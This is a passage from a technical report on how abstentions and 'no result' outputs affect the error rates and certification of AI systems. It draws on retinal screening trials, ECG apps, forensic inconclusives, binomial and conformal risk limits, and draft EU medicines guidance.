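Questions with images and documents remain difficult. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that three models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never abstained on unanswerable questions under an ordinary prompt. A severe warning about wrong answers made them abstain much more often, but no model working alone abstained on more than 75.7% of the unanswerable questions. The paper also gives results for always abstaining and never abstaining, which would be useful in any similar study. On one of its two datasets, never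 abstaining gives 60.6% accuracy on answerable questions and 0% on unanswerable ones.

### Scores that penalise wrong answers

Another approach combines the counts into one score that deducts points for errors. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked language models 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and told them that abstaining is better than being wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Because a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, under Chow's rule a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

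A model that always abstains would score 0. In November 2025 that would have put it fourth out of 36 models, because only three scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Scores have since risen sharply, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

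These net scores hide large differences in behaviour. Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, the most of any model, but its net score of 46 means that it also answers about 22% wrongly. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that a model did not answer correctly. Carbon's rate is 11%, which, together with its net score of 54, implies about 59% right answers and 5% wrong ones. Fable 5.1 would rank above Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one.

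The hallucination rate is also easy to confuse with selective risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. Carbon's selective risk is about 7%, leaving aside partly correct answers. Its 11% hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions it doesn't get right.

### Three counts of the same system

The example of 1,000 cases has 833 right answers, 17 wrong answers and 150 abstentions. Its error rate depends on how the tester counts the abstentions.

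| Treatment of abstentions | Calculation | Error rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 17/850 | 2% | If I get an answer, how likely is it to be wrong? |
| Counted as errors | 167/1,000 | 16.7% | How likely am I to leave without a right answer? |
| Counted as correct | 17/1,000 | 1.7% | How likely am I to leave with a wrong answer? |

A system that must always answer has an error rate of 8% under all three counting methods, so adding the abstention option appears to greatly reduce the error rate under two of them and greatly increase it under the other.

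The 2% matters most to someone who has a result, such as a doctor deciding whether to trust it. A clinic that has to find specialists for everyone else needs the 16.7%, although it counts a sensible abstention the same as a misdiagnosis. The 1.7% is fair only if every abstention leads to a safe next step. It is also the easiest to manipulate, because a vendor can lower it by making the system abstain more often, and it reaches zero if the system never answers. Publishing the three original numbers avoids the problem because anyone can then calculate the rate they need.

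How a benchmark counts cases without a result can change which model ranks first. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu and colleagues excluded pairs of tasks in which a technical error had spoiled a run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished very slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini had nine such pairs and Opus had four, so counting them as failures puts Opus ahead, though the gap is far too small to matter in either case.

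### Retinal readers

In April 2018, the FDA authorised its first autonomous AI diagnostic system, the retinal reader IDx-DR. The trial behind that decision, reported by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography operated the cameras after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images, and a specialist reading centre's grades of those images served as the reference.

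Sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. Both figures are corrected because the trial deliberately recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. Of the 852 people with a reference grading, 819 (96.1%) received a result. About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, but some needed up to five further attempts, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils.

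The sensitivity and specificity figures leave out the 33 people for whom IDx-DR returned "insufficient quality", of whom 10 had the disease. In the uncorrected counts, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people with the disease who received a result, or 87%. If the 10 without a result count as missed, sensitivity is 173 out of 208, or 83%, which is below the target. If they count as detected, because someone refers them to a specialist, sensitivity is 183 out of 208, or 88%.

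The second treatment matches the product's instructions. According to the FDA's summary, reprinted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, staff should always retest or refer a patient who gets no result. These figures are easy to get wrong. The same document gives the number of people whose images were of insufficient quality as 33 in one place and 38 in another.

Missing results also fall unevenly across patients. Among the 73 people whom the trial could not fully analyse (the 33 above and 40 without a reference grading), 48% had a clouded lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of everyone else. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst case, in which reference gradings for the 40 would all have contradicted IDx-DR. Sensitivity would then have been 80.7%.

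Clinics have since reported much higher no-result rates. IDx-DR gave no result for 84 of 865 patients (10%) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* and for 209 of 1,350 (15%) in *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*. Both studies excluded those patients when calculating accuracy. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, 89 of 495 patients (18%) had no result. For 81 of them, only one or two of the three human graders could read the images, so those images were probably borderline.

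The highest rate comes from a German diabetes centre. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports that IDx-DR gave no result for 571 of 1,716 patients, or 33%. The software rejected the images of 438 of them, and the other 133 lacked the necessary photographs. The centre did not use drops to widen the pupils, which probably explains much of the difference from the US trial. RetCAD, the other product in the study, scored every patient with at least one photograph, even when it flagged the image as poor.

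The table shows both studies under each way of counting. The columns that treat a missing result as a referral were calculated from the published numbers.

| Study and product | Sensitivity: patients with a result | Sensitivity: no result counted as a miss | Sensitivity: no result counted as a referral | Specificity: patients with a result | Specificity: no result counted as a needless referral |
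|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trial, IDx-DR | 87% | 83% | 88% | 90% | 86% |
| German centre, IDx-DR | 90% | 53% | 94% | 83% | 57% |
| German centre, RetCAD | 70% | 60% | 74% | 94% | 90% |

In the German study, the better product depends on what happens to patients without a result. If nobody follows them up, RetCAD detects more disease. If a specialist sees all of them, IDx-DR detects far more, and 2 patients with severe disease go undetected, compared with 13 for RetCAD. However, this requires 900 specialist appointments instead of 369. A centre with few specialists might still prefer RetCAD. It could also lower RetCAD's referral threshold, which the researchers showed would detect more disease while sending fewer patients to a specialist than IDx-DR.

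A low no-result rate can mean that a product accepts images it should reject. The software that Duggal and colleagues tested in Punjab had a very low rate because it read nearly all the photographs that human graders had judged unreadable. A tester therefore has to check both how many images a product accepts and whether those images are good enough.

Later clearances also report the share of patients who got a result, but they don't necessarily set a minimum for it. For the 2022 clearance of AEYE-DS, Innolitics lists pass marks for sensitivity and specificity, and reports only as an additional figure that 99.1% of patients got a result. For EyeArt, cleared in 2020, Innolitics reports that 96.5% of patients got a result in the group with the lowest share. Research papers are often less complete. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*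 cites a review of retinal AI in low- and middle-income countries, where nearly 31 of the studies reviewed had excluded ungradable images from their results.

### Consumer ECG software

Some watches and handheld devices record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and check it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The software can usually report atrial fibrillation, a normal rhythm or an inconclusive reading. Poor skin contact or a heart rate outside the software's range can cause an inconclusive reading.

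The FDA authorised the ECG app on the Apple Watch in 2018. In Apple's trial of about 600 people, the app had a sensitivity of 98.3% for atrial fibrillation and a specificity of 99.6%, but only among the 87.8% of recordings that it could classify. If unclassified recordings were equally common in people with and without the condition, counting them as errors would lower sensitivity to about 86% and specificity to about 87%. The 86% may still be too high, because atrial fibrillation often makes the heart beat fast, and the first version of the app could not check for it above 120 beats per minute.

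Inconclusive readings were more common in the BASEL Wearable Study (2023), which compared five consumer devices in 201 patients at a Swiss hospital. Depending on the device, 17% to 26% of readings were inconclusive. People at home usually sit still and try again, so the share of people who still have no result after several attempts would be more useful than the share of single readings that are inconclusive. The repeated attempts should then count as part of the test, as they did in the retinal trial.

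### How other fields count missing results

STARD, the standard checklist for papers on diagnostic accuracy, asks researchers to explain how they handled indeterminate results but doesn't prescribe a method. FDA guidance from 2007 calls discarding such results inappropriate. It suggests calculating accuracy twice, counting the uncertain results first as positive and then as negative, to show the range. For the IDx-DR trial, the first calculation gives a sensitivity of 88% and the second gives 83%.

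**Biometrics.** Engineers who test fingerprint and face recognition separate two kinds of failure. The failure-to-acquire rate is the share of attempts in which the sensor gets no usable sample. The false non-match rate is the share of usable samples from the right person that the software fails to recognise. If a fingerprint lock has a failure-to-acquire rate of 2% and a false non-match rate of 1%, it wrongly rejects 2% + (98% × 1%), or about 3%, of its owner's individual attempts. Engineers conventionally count a missing sample as a rejection because the door stays shut either way. A missing sample also keeps an impostor out, so failures to acquire lower the rate of false acceptances.

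This works well because everyone knows what happens when the lock gets no sample. An "insufficient quality" result from a retinal reader has no fixed consequence, since one clinic may refer the patient and another may do nothing. An assessor therefore has to find out what the clinic does before choosing how to count these results.

In forensic science, firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases and report that the same gun fired them, that different guns did, or that the comparison is inconclusive. In 2014 the Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, published a test of 218 examiners. In 2,178 comparisons of samples from different guns, the examiners correctly excluded a match 1,421 times, wrongly declared one 22 times and answered "inconclusive" 735 times.

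| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 22/1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 757/2,178 | 34.8% |
| Counted as correct | 22/2,178 | 1.0% |

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which reviewed forensic methods for the US government in 2016, used the 1.5% figure, reasoning that a court hears about a match only when an examiner has declared one. The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich objected in 2020 that ignoring inconclusive answers lets examiners avoid errors by declining hard comparisons. In their view, "inconclusive" is a mistake when the marks were clear enough to support a decision. Others reply that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the cartridge, so the answer can't be false.

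Both sides have a point, because the test designers knew which gun fired each cartridge but not whether the marks were clear enough to show it. In AI terms, they didn't know whether each comparison was answerable. One remedy is to have a separate panel judge this before the test. An "inconclusive" on a comparison the panel judged answerable would count as a false abstention, and a declared match on any other comparison would count as a false answer, even if it was correct.

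The same test shows why testers should also report inconclusive answers separately for each true answer. Examiners answered "inconclusive" on only 11 of 1,090 pairs from the same gun (1%), compared with 34% of pairs from different guns. An inconclusive answer in that test was therefore strong evidence that the guns were different, although a jury would probably take it as neutral. An AI system's "cannot determine" could also seem neutral but be evidence for one answer, if the system returns it far more often when that answer is true.

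## Proving a limit on errors among the answers given

In the example of 1,000 cases, the system made 17 errors in 850 answers, an observed error rate of 2%. A certifier can't conclude that the true rate is 2%, because a system with a true rate of 2.5% would make 17 or fewer errors in about one test out of five. The test can support an upper limit on the true rate, and that limit must be above 2%.

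### The exact binomial limit

The certifier looks for the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result. For k errors in n answers, the upper limit u at 95% confidence is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. The left side is the probability of k errors or fewer if the true rate is u. For 17 errors in 850 answers, u is just under 3%. To support a limit of 2%, the system could have made at most 10 errors.

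With no errors, the formula becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, and proving a limit of 1% requires 299 answers. At 85% coverage, it takes about 352 cases on average to get 299 answers, so a tester should plan for more cases or continue until the system has given 299 answers. One error raises the requirement to 473 answers, and two raise it to 628.

The formula assumes that the system doesn't change, that the reference answers are right, and that the answered cases are independent draws from the population the system will be used on, so ten photographs of one patient can't be counted as ten independent cases.

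A system that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the chance of passing in advance. If the limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%, a system has an 80% chance of passing with 179 answers. If the developer wants a separate certificate for each of 50 groups, with the same overall confidence, each group needs 450 answers. If the true rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407, so it often takes less work to build a system with an error rate well below the limit.

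### Choosing the threshold without spoiling the proof

The 3% limit holds only if the tester fixed the threshold before seeing the test results. Suppose a tester tries 100 thresholds on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the most permissive one whose calculated limit is below 3%. Each unsafe threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of them passes can be higher than 5%.

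A study of science exam questions probably shows the effect. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used half of the questions to choose among 100 thresholds, aiming for an error rate of at most 10%, then checked the result on the other half. The error rate should have exceeded 10% in at most 5% of repetitions, but did so in 9% to 11%, depending on the model. The search over thresholds is a likelier cause than the small sample of about 586 questions, which the researchers blame, because the exact binomial limit is valid for small samples too. Chance variation in the second half also contributed, since a measured rate can exceed 10% when the true rate doesn't.

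A valid procedure uses three sets of labelled cases:

1. Split the cases at random into sets for tuning, certifying and testing, keeping all the cases from one patient together.
2. On the tuning set, train the confidence score and choose candidate thresholds, ordered from strict to permissive.
3. Freeze the model, the score, the order of the thresholds and the definition of any groups.
4. On the certification set, calculate the limit for the strictest threshold. If it passes, move to the next. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.
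5. Run the chosen system once on the test set. The proof doesn't depend on this step, but a much higher error rate would expose a mistake, such as the same case appearing in two sets.

If the developer changes anything after step 4, the new version needs fresh certification data. Here is an invented certification set of 1,000 cases with a required limit of 3%.

| Threshold | Answers | Errors | 95% upper limit | Result |
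|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 3 | 1.9% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 650 | 9 | 2.4% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 850 | 17 | Just under 3% | Pass, so use this one |
| 0.90 | 930 | 33 | 4.7% | Fail, so stop |

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves that this sequence needs no correction for the number of thresholds. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the system passes the test at the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The alternative is to test all the thresholds and divide the 5% among them (the Bonferroni correction). With 100 thresholds, the system would have to pass each test at the 0.05% level, and an error-free test for a limit of 1% would take 757 answers instead of 299.

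When thresholds are tested in sequence from the strictest, one unlucky error at the first can end the procedure, because the strictest threshold produces the fewest answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the first threshold failed although later ones would have passed.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought this kind of guarantee to neural networks. The user sets a maximum error rate and a confidence level, and an algorithm searches for the threshold that lets the network answer the most cases while meeting both. With 5,000 labelled images, the search tries 13 thresholds and gives each one-thirteenth of the allowed chance of failure. The method is sound, but the limits in the results table look too low. For one image classifier, the paper reports a limit of 0.99% at 99.9% confidence. Its figures imply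 about 31 errors in 3,900 answers, for which the binomial formula gives a limit of about 1.3%, even before correcting for the search.

### Guarantees on average, for groups and for single cases

Conformal prediction, which Machcha and colleagues used to measure uncertainty on MedAbstain, gives a different guarantee. It assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and uses labelled cases to set the cut-off for including an answer in a set of possible answers. A system can answer if the set has exactly one member and abstain otherwise.

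A 90% guarantee applies to all cases, including those on which the system abstains. In 1,000 cases, the sets may miss the right answer 100 times. If all the misses fall among 500 single-answer sets, the error rate among the answers given, or selective risk, is 20%. A buyer who reads "90% guaranteed" as a 10% limit on selective risk would underestimate how high it could be.

Newer conformal methods directly control errors among the answers given. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) offers separate guarantees for errors per case received and errors per answer given. In the running example, these error rates are 1.7% and 2%. Both guarantees apply to averages over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so an average of 2% could come from nine systems at 1% and one at 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues' guarantee is stricter for a certifier because it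 bounds the probability that the particular system under examination exceeds the error limit.

Standard conformal risk control also assumes that greater caution never raises the measured error, but it can raise selective risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) avoids this assumption by calculating how much one extra labelled case could move the threshold. If the threshold is stable, the guarantee holds with a small allowance added to the limit.

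None of these methods limits the risk of error for an individual patient. Among the 850 answers, some patients may have had almost no risk of a wrong result and others a risk of 20%. Error rates can differ just as much between groups. The overall rate could still be 2% if 5 of the 17 answers given to patients with a rare condition were wrong.

Salem and colleagues measured what it costs to protect groups. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard. When the mix changed between calibration and use, a single threshold broke the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. In a test with an unchanged mix, separate thresholds for each level eliminated the breaches for two of the three models, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B. (The levels came from the model's own confidence, which makes the example somewhat artificial. The single threshold still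 failed when the researchers used another model's scores to define difficulty.)

Error limits are hard to prove for rare groups because they supply few cases. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a random sample would need about 17,600 patients to give the 299 error-free answers required for a 1% limit in that group. The certifier could instead recruit extra patients from the group, or state that the certificate does not cover it separately. Merging the group with a larger one makes certification easier but brings back the original problem.

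### Wagner's certificate with two limits

Wagner certified two limits at once because answer confidence and answerability need different signals. The system could answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions it would get wrong, with 90% confidence that both limits held. Wagner trained the scores and set both thresholds on one part of the SelfAware questions, certified the thresholds on a second, and measured coverage on a third.

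| Model | Unanswerable questions answered (upper limit) | Would-be-wrong questions answered (upper limit) | Certified | Coverage of would-be-right questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 41 (7%) | 7 of 22 (52%) | No | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1 of 28 (16%) | 5 of 18 (50%) | No | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 of 41 (11%) | 9 of 22 (60%) | No | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 41 (7%) | 3 of 18 (38%) | Yes | 75% |
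| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 of 41 (7%) | 7 of 23 (50%) | Yes | 47% |

Gemma missed the second limit by two percentage points, and the 3B model missed the first by one. On Llama, a single threshold on answer confidence also passed, but it answered only 31% of the questions that the model would have got right. The two-threshold system answered 75% of them, and a trained combination of the two signals answered 81%. There were only 16 such questions, so these last two results differ by one question. The paper describes the two-threshold system as the only one to pass at 14B, but its detailed results show that a threshold on answerability alone also passed, with lower coverage.

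These limits are much weaker than a limit on selective risk. A system would satisfy the certificate if it answered 15 of 100 unanswerable questions, 50 of 100 that the model would get wrong and 75 of 100 that it would get right, but 65 of its 140 answers, or 46%, would be false. Wagner could not certify a much tighter limit on wrong answers because the certification sets had so few questions that the model would get wrong. Even answering 0 out of 18 such questions supports a limit of only 15%.

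Small sets also made certification partly a matter of luck. Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits for each of four models. Llama passed in 68 of them and Gemma in 18. The passing results were reliable, since at most one in 18 broke a limit on the test questions. But a developer who reshuffled the same data until the system passed would again be relying on luck, so a certifier should ask how many attempts the developer made.

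On the Reddit questions in CREPE, where the signals are weaker, Wagner certified a 15% limit on answering questions with false premises for four of the five models. Those four models answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

### Changed inputs

A certificate covers the population that supplied the certification data. Saeed and colleagues tested how well certified thresholds work outside that population. They had two small language models choose from lists of options, with a limit of 10% on errors, and then changed the inputs in nine ways, such as switching to bank customers' requests with 77 categories or adding a near-duplicate of an option. Repeating the nine changes across three training runs gave 27 tests per model.

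| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: coverage | Error rate | Tests over 10% | Qwen3-4B: coverage | Error rate | Tests over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold on the top option's probability | 43% | 16.0% | 15 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Certified threshold on a learned score | 38% | 6.4% | 5 | 56% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Conformal sets, answering if one option remains | 54% | 24.5% | 14 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 |

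The first two rows use the same proof, but the learned score also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options, and it worked much better on the smaller model. How well a certificate holds on new data therefore depends heavily on the confidence signal, which the proof takes as given. Moon's gate had the same problem when it failed to transfer between two sets of trivia questions.

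Even the better score fails under some changes. When Saeed and colleagues deleted the right option from the lists, the larger model with the learned score still answered 83% of the questions, and all of those answers were wrong.

New data can also make a limit unreachable at the old coverage. According to Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases to meet a limit α, where μ is its error rate when it answers everything. For the running example, with 8% errors and a limit of 2%, the minimum is about 6%. A system reaches this minimum only if every case it withholds would have been an error. If new data raised μ to 30%, the minimum would be 29%.

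In 16 tests with an error limit of 10%, Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. Without abstaining, the models would have been wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases, and the fixed thresholds broke the limit in 14 tests. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer also broke it in 14, at every speed of adjustment tried. A third method, which abstains until it has enough evidence that answering is safe, never broke the limit. It answered 65% to 97% of cases in easier tests, but it may have stayed within the limit in these 16 largely by abstaining.

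The third method needs the right answer for every case, including those the system doesn't answer. Kotte proves that labels for answered cases alone can't give the same protection if the data can change arbitrarily. While the system withholds answers on a type of case, it gets no evidence about whether answering has become safe, so the risk of its next answer is unknown. The cost of a guarantee that adapts therefore includes paying specialists to label unanswered cases.

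Such methods also let a certifier check the evidence at any time, whereas the ordinary binomial limit allows for only one look. They keep a running score that starts at 1, grows with each right answer and shrinks with each wrong one. If the true error rate stays above the limit, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone looks. In one simple version, with a limit of 10%, a right answer multiplies the score by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. It takes 62 right answers in a row to reach 20, compared with 29 for a single binomial test. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses a separate score of this kind for each threshold and restarts it in each new period.

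Priye and colleagues found that the way to restore a certified system's accuracy depends on what has changed. They certified a system that sorts users' requests for 90% accuracy among its answers. When the share of requests outside its categories rose to 30%, accuracy fell to 75%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix raised it to 94%, with coverage of 46%. Accuracy is harder to restore when the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed, because reweighting corrects only for changes in the inputs. After a 5% change of this kind, recalibrating with new labels restored accuracy but roughly halved coverage. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system abstained on everything.

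### Model updates

Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on new kinds of data and certified new thresholds. On the original kind of data, the larger model then had an error rate of 4.7%, but the smaller one had a rate of 11.6%, above the 10% limit. The 11.6% figure comes from one training run and about 260 answers, so the true rate could be below 10%. A certificate with 90% confidence will also sometimes fail.

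A developer can safely reuse certification cases for a new version only if nobody used them to develop it. A developer who studies the failures, fixes them and runs the same cases again is using the certification set as a tuning set. After several updates, the supply of unused labelled cases may limit how often the developer can release a certified version.

### Meeting the limit by answering almost nothing

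With a stricter error limit of 5%, one version of Saeed and colleagues' system stayed within the limit in all 54 tests. But it answered 0% of cases with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger, and the researchers call its record "vacuous". *Knowing When Not to Answer* points out that very low coverage also weakens the evidence. If a system answers 20 cases out of 1,000 and makes no errors, the lowest error limit this can support is 14%.

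A minimum coverage requirement would make such a system fail. The certifier should prove coverage in the same way as the error limit, using the number of answers among all the cases. To have 95% confidence in both limits together, the certifier can calculate each at 97.5% confidence. In the running example, the certifier can then claim an error rate of at most 3.2% and coverage of at least 83%. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) extends the idea to systems in use, with running limits on how high errors and how low coverage can be.

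The error limit and the coverage requirement have to be compatible. By Kotte's formula, a system with a forced error rate of 8% can't meet both a 2% error limit and a 95% coverage requirement, however good its confidence score is. The developer would have to improve the underlying answers or ask the certifier to relax one of the requirements.

Overall coverage also doesn't show which people get no answers. A retinal reader could reach 85% coverage by answering for nearly everyone except patients with cataract. In one of Priye and colleagues' tests, some types of request had no certified answers. A certifier who cares about a particular group therefore needs both a minimum coverage and an error limit for that group, and a test that includes enough of its members to support both.

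## What regulators and standards require

A certifier can demand both an error limit and a minimum coverage, but regulators seldom set a number for either. The most explicit text on abstention is *Annex 22*, a draft guideline for factories that make medicines. PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, prepared the draft with inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The table compares it with the EU AI Act, two FDA regulations on medical devices, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, and a private scheme run by the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the private scheme.

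| Rule | Legal force and status, December 2026 | Must the system be able to abstain? | Must anyone report the no-result rate? | Numerical limit on errors or coverage | What must follow an abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Guideline, still a draft | No, but the manufacturer should consider it | No rule | None, but no worse than the process replaced | No rule |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No rule | No rule, but the provider must declare accuracy | None, but accuracy must be "appropriate" | No rule, but a person must be able to override or stop the system |
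| FDA, retinal software | Binding, in force | No rule | Not by name, but the label must summarise performance for each output | None | No specific rule, but the label must stress follow-up care |
| FDA, consumer ECG software | Binding, in force | No rule | Not by name, but tests must show that recordings are good enough to analyse | None | No specific rule, but the label must explain how to interpret results |
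| UN Regulation No. 157, lane keeping | Binding in countries that apply it, in force | Yes, in effect | No, but the car must record each request to take over | None, but it must avoid collisions that a careful driver would avoid | The driver takes over or the car stops |
| TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue | Voluntary, in use | Not a core requirement | Not a core requirement | Depends on the product's risk | Not a core requirement |

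None of the five public rules sets a minimum coverage, and only the driving regulation specifies, step by step, what must happen when the system reaches its limits.

### Draft Annex 22 on medicines manufacturing

The draft covers machine-learning models whose output directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example would be a camera system that inspects glass vials and accepts or rejects each one.

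Under clause 9.1, when a manufacturer tests such a model, the system should log its confidence in each prediction, "where applicable". An inspector could use that log to work out how many vials the model would have judged at a different threshold, and how many of those judgments would have been wrong. The clause doesn't cover logging in daily use.

Clause 9.2 has two parts of different strength. A model should have an appropriate threshold, so that it makes predictions "only when suitable". If its confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided". The manufacturer therefore has to think about an abstention option but may decide against one. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes the draft's thresholds as forcing an "undecided" flag, which overstates the clause. (GMP stands for good manufacturing practice, the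 quality rules for medicines factories.)

A confidence threshold would also miss some cases that call for abstention. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated factory incidents by risk. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. Reports from there lacked familiar words such as "sterile", and the tool rated every incident low or medium, including some that deserved a high rating. The quality team approved each rating because each looked plausible by itself. Checking which site had sent the report would have caught the problem, whatever the tool's confidence. Clause 10.4 of the draft covers regular monitoring of whether inputs still match the intended use, but it doesn't require the model to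 abstain on a case outside that use.

The draft doesn't specify where an undecided vial should go. Bhandari reads clause 9.2 as a rule for which cases go to a person, and most factories would probably arrange it that way. The draft's clauses on human review, 3.3 and 10.5, cover a different arrangement, in which a person makes the decision with the model's help and the manufacturer has tested the model less thoroughly for that reason. The manufacturer should then monitor that person's performance and keep records, and may have to review every output. Sending only the undecided cases to a person doesn't meet that standard.

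### No worse than the process replaced

Under clause 4.3, a model's pass mark should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The clause is hard to apply if nobody has measured the old process, and Drapeau believes most companies have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace. An abstention option also makes the clause harder to apply.

In an invented example, a batch of 10,000 vials includes 100 with glass particles. Inspectors who examine every vial catch 90 of the 100, so the model has to catch at least 90%. The model accepts or rejects 9,000 vials, of which 70 are defective, and it catches 67 of those, or 96%. It returns "undecided" for the other 1,000, which include the remaining 30 defective vials. The model passes if the manufacturer counts only the vials it judged, but the number of defective vials the factory catches also depends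 on how it handles the undecided ones.

| Process | Defective vials caught, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors examine everything, as before | 90 |
| Model, with inspectors examining the undecided vials | 88 |
| Model, with all undecided vials rejected | 97 |
| Model, with all undecided vials accepted | 67 |

The second row assumes that inspectors catch 21 of the 30 defective vials among the undecided ones, because these are hard for people too. To catch 90% overall in the old process, they must then have caught 69 of the other 70 defective vials. The model catches only 67 of those 70, even though its 96% looks better than the inspectors' 90%. Rejecting all the undecided vials would catch the most defects but also throw away 970 good vials.

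A manufacturer can avoid this mistake by comparing the whole new process with the whole old one. This seems closest to the purpose of clause 4.3, but the clause sets the pass mark for "a model", and the draft has no rule for counting undecided cases.

### Test size and omitted test data

Clause 5.2 calls for test sets large enough to measure performance "with adequate statistical confidence", both overall and in each subgroup. It gives no figure, but a binomial calculation could supply one. For example, 299 answers without an error in each subgroup would show with 95% confidence that the subgroup's error rate is below 1%.

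Under clause 7.3, a manufacturer that does not use all its test data should document, investigate and fully justify the omission. Clause 5.5 has a similar rule for cases excluded before the test. It is unclear whether either clause applies to an undecided vial, since the model received it and returned an output. A manufacturer could argue that it used the vial in the test and then leave it out of the accuracy figure.

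The test plan offers more protection. Clause 7.2 says that, before the test, the manufacturer should write down how it will calculate each measure, and clause 4.2 requires approved pass marks by then. An inspector can read the plan to see whether undecided cases count as errors, as correct results or not at all. The manufacturer can still choose a favourable method, but must do so before seeing the results.

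### The exclusion of language models

The draft covers only models that stay fixed in use and always return the same output for the same input. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and the draft states that they should not be used in critical applications. Manufacturers may use them for other work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

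Drapeau argues that the draft's controls fit language models badly. A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen, and it may not notice when the provider changes the model. Drapeau also objects to clause 9.2 because the probability a language model assigns to its words doesn't estimate whether they are true, so the "undecided" flag would depend on an ability the model may lack. That objection is too strong for short answers, since GPT-4o's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions once Kumaran and colleagues had corrected them. It is stronger for a long report on a factory incident, where some statements may be sound and others invented, and a single probability for the whole text would not distinguish them.

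### No final text after the EMA workshop

PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) announced the draft on 7 July 2025. The consultation closed on 7 October and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final document by the end of the year.

Many commenters wanted to use language models. On 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA held a workshop on what controls could make that safe. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists the questions for the experts, including how to ensure "timely escalation" when guardrails fail or detect uncertainty. Guardrails are checks placed around a model, so one that detects uncertainty works much like an outside gate. Clause 9.2 leaves open what happens to undecided cases, and an answer to the escalation question would fill that gap. EMA also asked whether some critical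 decisions are unsuitable for generative AI under any combination of guardrails and human oversight.

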